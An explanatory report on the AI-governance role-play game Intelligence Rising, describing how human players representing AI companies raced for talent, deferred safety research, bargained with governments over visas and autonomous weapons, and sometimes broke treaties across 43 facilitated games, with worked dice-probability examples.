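# How Players Representing AI Companies Behave in the Game Intelligence Rising

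## The game and what company teams do in it

Intelligence Rising is a role-play game about the development of very advanced artificial intelligence. Small teams play governments and technology companies over an imagined decade or so. A facilitator runs the session, decides how each team's moves turn out, and tells the players what has happened in the world. This kind of discussion-based simulation is called a tabletop exercise. Armies have taught strategy with war games since the late eighteenth century, and businesses and medical schools now run role-plays of their own. The designers of Intelligence Rising wanted to explore how a race to build advanced AI could go and to make players more aware of its dangers.

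Between September 2020 and July 2024, three facilitators ran 43 games of one version of Intelligence Rising. They noticed that company teams, each a group of players representing one AI developer, behaved in similar ways from game to game. It is hard to say whether real developers would do the same. The answer depends partly on the game's rules, which determine what a company team can do, what it can hide and what counts as winning.

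Three published accounts cover the game. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020), a conference paper, describes the early versions and the first patterns that the designers noticed. Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox are also the three facilitators. In October 2024, they and Alexander Saeri posted a preprint of the facilitators' reflections on the 43 games. Saeri did not facilitate any of the games but led the discussions in which the other three pooled their impressions. The finished version, *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025), appeared in the journal *Futures* and is the main source on how company teams play.

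### From free role-play to a game with rules

In July 2017, Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge tried out an AI role-play with Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. *Intelligence Rising*, CSER's page on the game, says that this session inspired the project and that it "did not end well". Avin still liked the method. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, a book chapter on foresight techniques, Avin (2024) writes that the game came directly from his conclusion that good scenario role-plays are an important tool for exploring AI futures.

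For the next two years there were hardly any rules. Players chose their own roles, which ranged from presidents and defence ministers to robotics firms, advocacy groups and the United Nations, and could attempt anything they had time to think of. More than 30 such events took place, each with between 3 and 70 participants. In one game, three players acted as the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. The scenario ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1 per cent, a universal basic income, and reports of a human-level AI that sources were 25 to 75 per cent confident was safe. Avin and colleagues found it difficult to identify patterns because the scenarios varied so much, and every result depended on the facilitator's own view of the world.

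A five-day design workshop in Oxford in 2019 produced the first tabletop version, in which eight players took fixed roles in four organisations. The United States and China each had a president and a defence chief, and Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Tencent (a Chinese internet company) each had a chief executive and a head of the AI lab. The designers also added a fixed map of AI research and a scarce supply of researchers to see how competition for a limited input would affect the players.

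A second workshop followed in February 2020. Because of the pandemic, the designers then moved the game online, to Google Slides and the chat service Discord. They also wrote formal conditions for winning and losing and simplified the research map. The 43 games used this online version, including those played in person, where players opened the materials on laptops and phones. In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree" that reflects newer research on how to regulate AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues excluded games with that addition from their analysis.

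### What a company team can do

Four teams play, two representing the governments of the United States and China and two representing companies. The companies in the reported games include Alphabet and Microsoft from the United States and Tencent and Baidu from China. Microsoft was included mainly because it invested a billion dollars in OpenAI in 2019. Teams usually have two or three members. There are few teams because, in earlier free-form versions of the game, players who neither conducted advanced AI research nor had direct authority over it had little to do and rarely changed the outcome. Start-ups appear only as outside shocks.

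Each turn represents two years. The teams first negotiate, publicly or privately, and then each commits to its moves without knowing what the others have chosen. The facilitator resolves all the moves together. A company therefore has to choose its moves before it knows whether other teams will keep the promises they made during negotiation.

A company team decides two things every turn. The first is its two policy actions, which it can word freely. *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, an undated set of briefing slides for players, lists four resources a team can draw on: soft power for shaping public opinion, attracting researchers and influencing laws; hard power for military action; cyber power for hacking or defending against it; and a budget for hiring or for building up the other three. The game keeps a score for each. Because of the two-action limit, a company that uses one action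 to lobby Washington and the other to guard its servers can't also hire away a rival's staff that turn.

The other decision is the research allocation, which is how the team divides its AI research capacity among projects. This capacity is often called "talent" in the game, though it includes researchers, data and computing power. The team must assign all of it every turn, either to basic research or to products and capabilities that earlier research has made possible.

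The technology tree, a fixed map of which advances must come before others, determines what players can research. In the online version, it has four levels and two lanes, one for AI that models language and the world and one for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. On sample cards in the slides, a general language model adds one point of talent, a product that continues a user's text adds one point of budget, and automated propaganda adds one point of soft power. Research can thus provide resources for more research. The designers made AI progress in the game faster than their own median forecasts, partly so that politics would still look familiar when the game ended.

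Some applications also bring "concerns", harmful consequences that players can try to reduce with later actions. Concerns affect a shared score for global stability, which starts at 7 out of 10. In the example that Gruetzemacher and colleagues give, the score has dropped to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn.

Teams may keep policy actions or research allocations secret, and the facilitator then resolves them privately. Under the rules in the slides, however, at least one of the two actions must be public. A company can publicly sign a joint statement on safety and run a hidden research project in the same turn.

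According to *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a team can win by getting one of its scores, budget included, three points above the next highest and holding that lead for a full turn, or by safely developing one of the technologies at the top of the tech tree. All four teams lose if global stability reaches zero or if any team develops one of those technologies without sufficient safety measures.

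### The facilitator's judgement and the safety check

The facilitator usually decides what a freely worded move achieves by using several six-sided dice, with a 5 or a 6 counting as a success. If one success is enough, a move with *n* dice works with probability 1 − (2/3)ⁿ, which is 33 per cent for one die, 56 for two, 70 for three and 80 for four.

Outcomes depend less on the dice than this arithmetic suggests, because the facilitator chooses which rolls a move requires. If the US team tries to nationalise a company, for example, the facilitator may require one roll for opposition in Congress and another for the company's court challenge, set against the company's soft power. When teams sign a treaty, the facilitator may ask each of them in secret whether it will comply, and indicate how easy cheating would be given the effort put into verification. The facilitator can also announce a breakthrough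 by someone outside the game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the three facilitators did not all rule the same way on nationalisation, or on how safe an advanced system was.

That last ruling matters most because games often end on it. The most advanced AI in the game's technology tree is what the designers call radically transformative AI (RTAI), which can change society as much as farming or industrialisation did. It comes in two forms. One is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which in the game means a single system that pursues goals as an agent. The other is Comprehensive AI Services, the researcher Eric Drexler's idea of many separate AI services that together can do what a general system could.

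A team that has completed the research can deploy its system, though in almost all games the facilitator first offers it an explicit choice to delay. If the team goes ahead, a dice roll called the safety check decides whether the system is safe. Safety technologies are separate items in the tree, and to get them teams have to use research capacity that could otherwise have gone into reaching RTAI sooner. Even a treaty that holds development back until everyone is highly confident of safety typically ends with a safety check.

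Two or more teams often reach RTAI on the final turn. Each then rolls separately for the safety of its own system, and a company's precautions affect only its own roll. One unsafe system is enough to spoil the ending for everyone. If each system had an 80 per cent chance of being safe, for example, the chance of a good ending would be 80 per cent with one team deploying, 64 per cent with two and about 51 per cent with three.

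### An illustration: one turn for an Alphabet team

The following turn is fictional. Its moves resemble the examples in the *Futures* article, and its dice rolls follow the rules in the slides and the 2020 paper, in which a team rolls one die for each point of talent on a project.

In the third turn, four years into the story, Alphabet's three players have six points of talent. The facilitator opens by reporting that automated propaganda has disrupted an election in the United States and that global stability has fallen from 7 to 5.

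When negotiation begins, the US team wants Alphabet to develop autonomous weapons. Alphabet's players are reluctant but would like more visas for foreign researchers, and the two sides agree to talk about weapons next turn if the visas are granted. Microsoft's players then suggest that each company put one point of talent into safety research, and Alphabet agrees.

The team meets privately to choose its moves. For its public action, it spends budget on new research hubs in Europe and Africa, hoping to attract talent. For its secret action, it uses cyber power to protect its systems. One player argues for putting two points of talent into safety, but the others point out that Tencent may be close behind, and they settle on one. The team puts four points into the next basic technology in the language lane and the last point into a product that should bring in money.

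After all the teams hand in their moves, the facilitator rolls the dice. One of the three dice for the hubs shows a 5, so Alphabet gains a point of talent. One of the four dice for basic research shows a 6, which opens the next level of the language lane. The product die shows a 3 and the safety die a 2, so both projects fail. The research had an 80 per cent chance of success with four dice, and the safety project had a 33 per cent chance with one.

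The Chinese team has launched a secret cyber operation to copy Alphabet's research, and the facilitator rolls for attack and defence in private. The defence succeeds, and Alphabet's players learn only that somebody tried to get in. Microsoft has also kept its research allocation secret, so Alphabet cannot tell whether Microsoft put anything into safety.

The facilitator then publicly announces that there is a striking new language system, workers are anxious, and global stability is at 4. Alphabet begins the next turn with seven points of talent and no new safety technology, and it has not finished its conversation about weapons.

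### The behaviours that the accounts report

The 2020 paper draws on only a few games with fixed rules, but it already reports that players in almost all of them used whatever resources they had to pursue more and more advanced technology. It also reports that companies and governments formed several kinds of alliances.

The later article draws on far more play, though its findings are the recollections of three people who both designed and ran the game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that company teams race one another, gather talent from any source they can, and leave safety work until the endgame (the last turn or turns, when at least one team is close to RTAI). The same teams put considerable effort into persuading governments that safety matters. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), a news report on the game, picked out this contrast from the preprint, which described firms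 as "emphasizing safety to governments but often deprioritizing it internally".

Company teams also bargain with governments for resources and favourable rules. Late in the game, American companies often enter public-private partnerships, in which they work jointly with a government without being fully nationalised. Companies cooperate with each other too, most often on safety research. In a few games, teams reach a wider agreement to slow down or to build RTAI jointly. Defection, in which a team secretly breaks an agreement it has joined, is common in those games.

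## Racing between companies and the delay of safety work

Much of the race between company teams is a contest for researchers. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that company teams often use their policy actions to recruit, and that they poach staff from each other. In one example, Tencent's players create university scholarships and recruit through the company's popular video games. Company teams also favour research projects that raise their research capacity, and they compete to reach each promising advance first.

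### Why company teams build capacity first

A point of talent is worth most at the start of the game, because it adds a die to the team's research in every later round. A game lasts four to six rounds, according to the slides for players, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*. In a five-round game, a point gained in the first round adds a die in each of the other four, while a point gained in the fourth round adds only one die. Poaching also takes dice away from a rival, so if Alphabet hires away one point of Microsoft's talent, the gap between the two companies changes by two points.

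Some research projects, such as the general language model, give the team a point of talent that it can put into its next project. Products that bring in budget add talent more slowly, because the team has to use a policy action to turn the money into researchers. Other projects help indirectly by making the company more attractive to potential recruits.

The designers based this part of the game on what they had seen in the AI industry in 2019, when researchers were gathering at DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory. Talented people there made breakthroughs, which attracted other talented people. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI, Anthropic and other competitors have since made it harder to argue that the leader takes everything, but they still think that, other things being equal, the best researchers prefer to work together at the laboratories making the most exciting advances.

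A company that has gained capacity by recruiting can also advance in both lanes of the technology tree in the same turn, while a smaller rival has to choose one. If one success is enough to complete a project, a company that rolls eight dice for a single project has a 96 per cent chance of completing it. If it splits the dice evenly between two projects, each has an 80 per cent chance, so the company completes 1.6 projects on average.

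Teams also compete for computing power. In around a third of the most recent games, the Chinese government team invaded Taiwan, mainly to take over chipmaker TSMC's factories. This set American companies back considerably. The facilitators found that disrupting the chip supply tended to slow AI research without stopping it, and made teams trust each other less.

### Competing for the next advance

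How hard companies race depends partly on how much of each other's research they can see. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that when all research is public, a race between company teams "almost always" develops, with each trying to advance its technology as quickly as possible. They don't explain why, but the way the game works suggests two reasons. Public research shows every team how close its rivals are. It also lets rivals use a company's basic breakthrough to attempt the next step, so the company that published it may have only a turn to benefit from its lead.

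Companies can also compete in secret. A team's chance of completing a secret project often depends on whether it can hack its rivals or keep them out. Theft of AI models, or of the methods behind them, was one of the most common events across all the games. Players who had neglected security often realized late that someone else might benefit from everything they had built.

Avin and colleagues saw players press on with research even when the value of the next advance was unclear, and even when earlier advances had proved risky or destabilising. As the number of possible projects grew, some players felt overwhelmed and picked one at random, or settled quickly on one that looked good enough. Others aimed for a particular technology far up the technology tree. In the later games, players with technical AI backgrounds often concentrated on capabilities and breakthroughs, while those from policy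 or business paid more attention to governance or markets.

Companies race most independently when governments give them a lot of freedom and ignore the risks. In most games, governments back particular companies instead, and in a large minority, the two states compete directly. The kind of race can change after an American election. Gruetzemacher told Axios that race conditions are "very sensitive to changes of power in the United States".

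When both governments intervene little, American companies are more likely to reach RTAI quickly and ahead of Chinese ones, but often without addressing safety. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe an especially dangerous version in which the race narrows to two American companies that both ignore or minimise safety work, which makes China more likely to attack. In quite a few games, the side in second place attacked to stop the leader, and the facilitators never saw military conflict improve an ending. Fighting can destroy data centres and safety research, and it gives the surviving developers a strong reason to deploy whatever they have. A company that neglects safety to get ahead may therefore lose its lead to an attack before it rolls for the safety of its system.

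### Safety work in the endgame

Company teams pursuing RTAI put most of their research capacity, publicly or secretly, into basic research that opens the next level of the technology tree. Some ignore safety until the very end. As they approach RTAI and prepare to deploy it, they hastily assign capacity to the safety technologies they still lack and urge other teams to do the same.

A large company would often give up very little by starting safety work earlier. Suppose it has eight dice on its main project and moves one to a safety project that has none. If each project needs one success, the main project's chance falls from 96 to 94 per cent, while the safety project's chance rises from zero to 33 per cent. But the company could also move that die to another capability project, such as a second product or basic technology. That project would have the same 33 per cent chance, and it might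 bring in money or researchers for the next turn.

Waiting also seems attractive because companies grow, so the same safety work later takes a smaller share of their talent. One point is a quarter of the talent of a company that starts with four points, but only a tenth if the company grows to ten. A team that intends to work on safety eventually can tell itself that doing so will be easier in two turns.

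A team that waits loses the chance to respond to failures. For example, a company might still need three safety technologies and have six dice to use on them, with one success completing each. If it rolls all six on the last turn, two for each technology, it has a 17 per cent chance of completing all three. If it rolls three dice a turn earlier, one for each technology, it can use the remaining three on whatever is still missing, and its chance rises to 29 per cent. Both chances are low, which is a reason to devote more dice to safety as well as to roll them sooner.

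Gruetzemacher and colleagues also point out that safety research does not automatically reach everyone who needs it. A company may keep its work private because publishing it could reveal how to build more capable systems. Other developers may overlook public research, lack the technical skill to use it, or have too little time to adapt it to a system it was not designed for. Some teams therefore enter the endgame much better prepared than others, and uncertainty about who has done what adds to the instability. The three facilitators concluded that teams cannot leave coordination on safety research until the last moment.

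Some company teams try to avoid paying for safety alone. Along with their other requests for help, they ask governments to invest in safety or to organise investment by several teams. This is reasonable because one unsafe system can spoil the ending for everyone, but each team would also prefer somebody else to pay. Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not expect companies and states ever to contribute equally, and they think shared safety research is worth having even if some teams free-ride.

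### What company players say and what they do

Company teams advocate for safety to both sides. An American company, for example, may make the case to the Chinese government as well as its own. Most of this advocacy happens during the negotiation phase, when a team can talk about safety without using a policy action or a point of talent.

Company players sometimes act on what they say by assigning research capacity to safety projects, occasionally in coordination with other companies, or by helping to create a joint organisation with a government.

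In almost every game, at least one team starts to champion AI safety, sometimes only midway through. The facilitators suggest that this could reflect a player's own convictions or a cynical attempt to gain soft power. A company can use soft power to attract researchers, so its players could talk about safety sincerely and still gain an advantage in the race by doing so.

In the clearest example of a gap between public promises and private conduct, Microsoft's players sign a treaty not to advance the frontier of AI capabilities until all the safety research is complete, then continue capabilities research in secret. The rules allow a team to sign a treaty and break it in the same turn. Other teams may not find out unless one of them hacks Microsoft or the treaty includes inspections, and any signatory that keeps its promise falls behind.

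Gruetzemacher and colleagues think such behaviour shows why outsiders should rigorously audit companies developing RTAI. Players rarely prioritised these audits. American companies acted without their government's knowledge much more often than Chinese companies did, partly because the Chinese company and government teams usually worked closely together.

In most games, most teams, not just companies, used underhand tactics in private while criticising other teams' unethical behaviour in public. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say this is to be expected in a game where one team's gain is implicitly another's loss. They single out companies' behaviour as "hypocritical" because companies cut corners on safety in the endgame after spending so much time warning everybody else about the danger. They add that no team chose to delay deployment over imminent safety concerns.

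Many of the people playing companies knew about AI safety concerns before the game. A player could believe every warning they gave to a government and still hurry because a rival seemed likely to deploy first and with less care, so hypocrisy may not fully explain their behavior. The facilitators attribute the corner-cutting to the race. If they are right, giving the players more information about the risks would probably not have changed their behavior much.

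### Several companies reaching RTAI at once

Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise the usual result of the race as "winners take all rather than winner takes all". Often, more than one team develops RTAI on the final turn. In their example, a basic breakthrough becomes public, either because a team made it earlier or because the facilitator introduces it as an outside discovery. Several companies then simultaneously put much of their research capacity into building and deploying RTAI.

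Theft can have the same effect. Late in the game, one side often has the best AI research while the other has the strongest cyber power and can use it to steal what it failed to develop. A theft while the facilitator is resolving the final turn may lead to an attack or hurried negotiations. Sometimes nobody responds, and both sides then roll for the safety of their systems.

The two-year turns also make ties more likely, because a company that might have been six months ahead has no lead. If two companies each put four dice into deploying RTAI and need one success, each has an 80 per cent chance of finishing that turn, and there is a 64 per cent chance that both will.

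Because each system has a separate safety check, the overall risk then grows with the number of systems. If every system has a 90 per cent chance of being safe, the chance that all of them are safe is 81 per cent with two systems and 73 per cent with three. To keep the overall chance at 90 per cent, each system would need about a 95 per cent chance of being safe if two companies deploy, and about 96.5 per cent if three do. A level of safety that seems acceptable to one company can therefore be too low once its rivals deploy as well.

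These figures assume that systems fail independently, which is true of separate dice rolls. Real companies might all rely on the same flawed safety method, which would make their systems more likely to fail together. If two systems were each 90 per cent likely to be safe, the chance that both are safe would then be between 81 and 90 per cent.

A careless rival also reduces the benefit of a company's own safety work. Suppose Microsoft is about to deploy a system with a 60 per cent chance of being safe, and Alphabet one with an 80 per cent chance. The chance of a good ending is 48 per cent. If Alphabet does more safety work and raises its figure to 90 per cent, the overall chance rises to 54 per cent. The gain is six percentage points, but it would have been ten if Alphabet had been deploying alone. Even if Alphabet's system were certain to be safe, there would still be a 40 per cent chance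 of disaster.

Alphabet could do more for everyone by not deploying, since the chance of a good ending would then be 60 per cent. But its players would no longer be able to win through RTAI. If they deploy, and the facilitator counts every team with a safe system as a winner, they have a 54 per cent chance of winning. A team that mainly wants to win will deploy, even though this makes disaster more likely.

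### Companies compared with governments

Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that players generally portrayed AI companies as more irresponsible about safety than the American or Chinese government, especially in the endgame. They saw players representing China take safety at least as seriously as those representing the United States. The Chinese government team would often put research capacity into safety, or have Tencent do so, and raise the subject with American companies.

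This comparison comes from the facilitators' impressions of many games, and it partly reflects the teams' different positions. Companies usually have more research capacity than governments, and an American company often keeps the final decision about deploying RTAI even when it partners with its government. A company team therefore has more opportunities to be reckless with an advanced system, and the facilitators could not see what an American government team would have done with the same opportunities.

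Comparing Western and Chinese organisations in the game also means comparing how players portrayed them. Most of the players came from the United States and Europe, and many were much more comfortable playing Western organisations than Chinese ones. The facilitators doubted that feeling confident in a role meant playing it accurately.

Government teams had a better record on AI safety but were not necessarily less dangerous overall. In the games where the side in second place attacked the leader, a government was usually among the attackers. In a few games, the fighting included nuclear weapons.

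## How company teams seek government support

A company team can hire researchers and run projects by itself, but it needs a government to issue visas, change the law or defend its laboratories with troops. A government team usually has less research capacity than the companies, so it needs their help if it wants advanced AI. So company and government teams bargain throughout the game.

When Avin and colleagues designed the first version with fixed rules, they wanted to see how states and companies would get on as AI made the companies richer, and whether states would "pick up the tab" for harm that their favoured companies caused. In the earlier free-form games, players had tried lobbying governments, taxing technology companies and breaking them up. Alliances between a government and a company from the same country could be stable.

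### What each side wants

Companies first want resources from governments. Gruetzemacher and colleagues give examples in which the US government offers more visas to AI researchers and the Chinese government invests in chip manufacturing. States also fund companies directly or buy their services.

Companies also want favourable regulation, and American companies often expect this or another benefit before they will coordinate with their government. They may not have to bargain very hard for it, because government players often struggle to think of inventive regulation and tend to react to harms that have already appeared. Some are still working on misinformation and data governance while companies are pursuing RTAI or automating jobs on a large scale. The actions a government uses to repair damage from earlier products also leave it fewer for regulating new ones.

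A company with the best research also needs protection, because other teams will try to steal that research. Companies and governments sometimes use a policy action to pool their cyber power against an attack they expect. Pooling can remove the attacker's advantage, but the result still depends on dice, so some thefts still succeed.

Company teams also ask governments to fund safety work. If a government puts two dice into a safety technology that needs one success, the project has a 56 per cent chance of succeeding, and the company can keep all its own dice on capabilities.

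In return, companies mainly offer their research capacity. They can also help with attacks when the side in second place tries to stop the leader. In one example, Microsoft assists the US government in a cyber operation against a secret Tencent project to build RTAI. In another, Tencent and the Chinese government jointly try to halt Alphabet's work on RTAI, or to get into a position to steal it.

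The terms of government support shift in the companies' favour as the game goes on. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that American companies grow until their research capacity and ready cash match or exceed what the government could devote to AI. By then, public money should matter less to a company than legal favours and military protection, which it can't easily get elsewhere.

American politics also limits what a company can get from Washington. Every second turn, the facilitator holds a presidential election, decided by a dice roll adjusted for factors like unemployment and foreign interference. Before an election, the US government team may use its actions only to help its own party win. In a five-turn game with elections after the second and fourth turns, that could take up four of its ten policy actions. A new president from the other party tends to break with the old strategy,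 so a company can't be sure that a promise of visas or light regulation will last.

### Bargains over autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person directing them, are a common source of tension between the US government and American companies. The government usually raises the subject. It wants the weapons, but the companies have much more of the research capacity needed to develop them.

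Company teams often argue among themselves about the request. Some refuse, but in quite a few games American companies agree to develop the weapons in exchange for government resources. Gruetzemacher and colleagues add that companies often object to this work in principle but "many times" do it in secret as part of a deal with the government.

A team can hide its whole research allocation, so a company can build weapons in secret and keep any soft power it has gained from a reputation for responsibility. This would be a good reason for players to choose secrecy, though the facilitators do not say it is the players' reason.

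Such a deal helps a company more in the race if the company makes it early. Suppose that in the second of five turns, Alphabet puts two of its six dice into a weapons project, and the visas it receives in return bring in one point of talent from the third turn onwards. Alphabet gives up two rolls on its own research and gains three later. If it made the same deal in the fourth turn, it would give up two rolls and gain only one. A company team that cares only about its research should therefore ask for more in return later in the game.

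The government has reason to accept these terms. Military power rarely plays a major part before the endgame, except around Taiwan, so the weapons are most likely to be useful late. But the government risks granting the visas and receiving no weapons in that turn. The chance of this is 44 per cent if the project needs one success and is rolled with two dice.

The bargain can also hurt the company, which may lose its own data centres in the fighting that breaks out near the end of the game. Teams sometimes use autonomous weapons in that fighting, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues consider such weapons inherently destabilising.

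### From courtship to partnership

In the early turns, US government players often try to persuade American companies to join forces with them or agree on a joint strategy. The companies lobby too, but they have not necessarily picked a side, since they try to convince both the US and Chinese governments that AI safety matters. It makes sense for the US government to approach companies early, when they are still fairly small and have more to gain from its help.

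By the middle of the game, these conversations tend to produce joint organisations. Some bring American companies together to work on safety, and others are public-private partnerships to develop new capabilities. Either side can make the first move, as companies sometimes back up their safety lobbying by helping to set up a joint body with a government.

The rules have no fixed procedure for founding an organisation, so the facilitator may merge two teams, form a new one, or treat the organisation as an outside body that no player controls. After a merger, the company's players have to agree on research with people who were negotiating against them a turn earlier.

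Governments usually take the initiative again towards the end of the game, when they try to nationalise companies or bring them into partnerships. In one example, the US government takes a majority stake in Microsoft's AI division. In another, it creates a partnership to build and deploy very advanced AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that cooperation usually happens only when governments intervene in this way.

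Complete nationalisation is harder and less common in the United States than in China, partly because facilitators make the US government pass extra checks. US government teams also very rarely use the Defense Production Act, which the facilitators describe as effectively allowing federal agencies to take control of companies critical to national security. The facilitators think companies avoid being taken over because they have so much soft and economic power by the late game. If so, companies are best able to resist a US government that waits until the endgame to take control.

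American partnerships vary from game to game, but they often let the company make the final decision on whether to deploy RTAI. The state keeps its military power and can use it to defend the company.

When the facilitator offers the chance to delay deployment, the company's players decide whether to accept. The government may therefore have to defend a system that it has no power to hold back. Military protection could make it easier for the company to wait, because a rival would find it harder to destroy its work in the meantime. But no team in the 43 games delayed over imminent safety concerns, so there is no sign that protection had this effect.

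### The Chinese and American patterns

The facilitator presents the Chinese government and the Chinese company as separate teams at the start of a game, but their players tend to spend most of their turns around the same table, planning their moves together without being told to. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the two teams as effectively acting as one.

A Chinese company team is usually ready to help when its government asks, and the two coordinate their research and policy actions. The facilitators say that nationalisation in China is therefore implicit to some degree throughout the game. They relate this to real life, where they see the Chinese state intervening more often in private firms and the firms representing its interests. The players, who were mostly Western, may have shared this view, whether or not Tencent's managers would really act that way.

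Formal nationalisation can still change the balance of power. In one example, China nationalises Baidu late in the game and gains enough cyber power for a decisive advantage. A large enough lead in cyber power wins the game, so a government could take over a company for its cyber power alone and win without finishing RTAI.

American companies usually side with the United States or other Western governments, but they remain separate from them and expect something in return for their help. They also deceive their government much more often than Chinese companies do, perhaps partly because of the seating. Tencent's players can't easily hide a research project from people who are helping them plan their turn, whereas Alphabet's players can make a promise to the US government and then leave to discuss whether to keep it.

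Gruetzemacher and colleagues think the Chinese arrangement often works better. In their games, China was generally more successful at coordinating the development of safe RTAI at home, largely because it could nationalise its companies so easily. They also found Chinese nationalisation more robust than American partnerships when the endgame became unstable, which they attribute partly to China's steadier politics.

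A merger between a government and a company could reduce risk because they can deploy one system instead of two, which means one fewer safety roll that could lead to a bad ending. They can also stop duplicating research and put the spare dice into safety. A foreign rival could still deploy an unsafe system or attack, so the facilitators think nationalisation works best alongside an international agreement. Only a few games had both, and in some of those a team secretly broke the agreement.

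### Three kinds of race

How closely companies work with their governments determines what kind of race they are in. Gruetzemacher and colleagues distinguish races between companies alone, between state-supported companies, and directly between states.

In a race strictly between companies, governments do not intervene, and the company teams decide what to research, how much to spend on safety and when to deploy. In the United States, whether the government intervenes often depends on which party is in power, so an election can abruptly start or end this kind of race.

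States more often compete through their companies, and this happens in most games. A government may fund a company, buy its services, form a partnership with it or support it in some other way. The facilitators find this natural for the United States because the government tends to care most about competing with China, while the companies want to develop AI quickly. The two can work together without agreeing on much else. A company with this support still makes many of its own decisions, but it has public resources and a government that wants it to win.

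States compete directly in a large minority of games. To do so, they often have to try to nationalise companies, because the companies have better research than the states do. The government may then make the decisions about safety and deployment that a company used to make.

The last two kinds are hard to tell apart. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that direct competition often requires nationalisation, in which they include public-private partnerships, but they also list partnerships among the ways states compete through companies. An American partnership seems closer to a state-backed company race if the company decides when to deploy, and closer to a race between states if the government owns most of the AI division. A game can also change from one kind to another as governments become more involved.

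Sometimes the Chinese state is heavily involved and the American state is not, so a Chinese company and its government act together against American companies that are largely on their own. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say this can make the race closer than when both governments stay out. The Chinese side still has to overcome the American companies' initial advantage in talent.

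## When company teams cooperate or hold back

Companies in the game cooperated even before it had fixed rules. Avin and colleagues list industry-wide agreements and joint safety work among the topics that came up in at least one free-form session. Companies also cooperated in the 43 later games, though rarely in ways that slowed the race.

### Safety research, joint bodies and shared defence

In the simplest form of cooperation, companies put research capacity into safety at the same time and share what they find. American companies sometimes cooperate more formally by setting up joint safety bodies in mid-game.

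Sharing results helps a lot under the dice rules. If Alphabet and Microsoft need the same safety technology and each puts two dice into it, each has a 56 per cent chance of getting it. If they keep their results private, the chance that both get it is 31 per cent. If they share, one success among the four dice is enough for both, and the chance rises to 80 per cent. Even a selfish company has a reason to share its safety results, because a rival's unsafe system would spoil the ending for that company too.

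A company also has a reason to leave the safety work to its partner. If Microsoft tells Alphabet that its safety project failed, it may be telling the truth, since a project with two dice fails 44 per cent of the time, or it may have secretly put both dice into capabilities. Alphabet can't tell which without spying on Microsoft.

Pooled cyber defence is probably easier to sustain, because a company that holds back its cyber power makes theft of its own research more likely. But allies usually pool their defences against a rival bloc, which helps them compete and does little to slow the race.

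Treaties can include both blocs. In the example Gruetzemacher and colleagues give, the United States and China lead the negotiations and the companies support the result. A company team can argue for a treaty and promise to follow it, but the two governments have to agree on the terms.

### Why cooperation usually comes from above

Gruetzemacher and colleagues think cooperation is hard because advanced AI promises so much money, power and control. Every powerful team is tempted to see AI development as a race and neglect the dangers they all share. The researchers mention climate change as another problem where cooperation has been very difficult even though it would help everyone.

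After years of running the game, the facilitators came to believe that information and lobbying are not enough to change how AI is developed, and that somebody has to change the developers' incentives. A government can do this in ways a rival company can't, by paying for safety work or making it a condition of support. It can also bring two companies' researchers into one organisation, through a public-private partnership or nationalisation, so neither company has to rely on the other's promise.

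Companies sometimes coordinate safety research among themselves. They seem to need a government mainly when cooperating could make them fall behind in the race. Governments have the same problem with each other. The US government can merge two American companies, but no team in the game has authority over both the US and Chinese governments.

Governments also tend to start late. Races often lead to negotiations in the endgame, especially when players portray American and Chinese leaders realistically. But the two states usually run out of time to agree on terms that suit both. When they draft a hurried agreement, a team often defects, and the game ends in cyber or military conflict.

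Early agreements do not always last. Teams sometimes take strong action on safety in the first turns and then shift to other goals. An American election can also undo diplomacy, particularly when a Republican president replaces a Democratic one and other states stop trusting American commitments.

The facilitators think the best approach is to recognise the danger early, build trust over years and eventually sign treaties with rigorous verification for both states and companies. These treaties would have to cover more than the speed of research, because a state that expects to lose the race may attack for fear that the winner will impose its values on everyone. The facilitators therefore came to see it as critical to guarantee the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic governments when one RTAI system is likely to dominate.

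Such a guarantee would be difficult to enforce. Gruetzemacher and colleagues imagine that China promises to let Western states develop their own RTAI even if China develops it first, and ask what would stop China from changing its mind. They think developers would have to build safeguards into the AI systems themselves, and somebody would have to oversee that work. A company that supports a well-verified treaty would therefore have to let outsiders see some of its most sensitive research.

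### The defection check

After a treaty, the facilitator can run an optional defection check, secretly asking each party whether it will comply or defect. The more effort the teams have put into verification, the harder it is to cheat. Companies that support the treaty appear to count as parties, so Alphabet could decide to break an agreement that the US government intends to keep.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't explain how the facilitator turns effort on verification into a chance of success, but that chance can affect whether a team gains by cheating. In an invented example, an Alphabet team that cares only about winning thinks it has a 25 per cent chance of winning if everyone complies, 60 per cent if it cheats unnoticed, and 10 per cent if it cheats and the others find out. Cheating then improves its chances as long as the risk of discovery is below 70 per cent.

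Suppose Alphabet expects Tencent to cheat and thinks that complying would leave it with only a 10 per cent chance of winning. If the other figures stay the same, Alphabet does better by cheating unless discovery is certain. Good verification therefore has to convince Alphabet that Tencent will comply, as well as deter Alphabet with the risk of being caught.

In the few games with an agreement to slow down or to develop RTAI jointly, at least one team with a lot of research capacity usually defected. Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not say how many times this happened or how often the defector was a company. American companies are obvious candidates because they tend to have the most capacity, and the article's clearest example of a broken treaty involves Microsoft.

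This result is possible even if most teams usually keep their word, because a single defection can make a treaty fail. If a treaty has four parties and each has an 80 per cent chance of complying, there is a 59 per cent chance that at least one will defect. That calculation treats the four decisions as independent, which isn't quite right because the Chinese government and company teams plan together.

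How much a defection matters depends on which team defects. A party with one die to spare could cheat for several turns without making progress, while a company with eight dice could soon be close to RTAI if everyone else has stopped. Once the deception comes out, global stability can fall sharply and the teams may start fighting.

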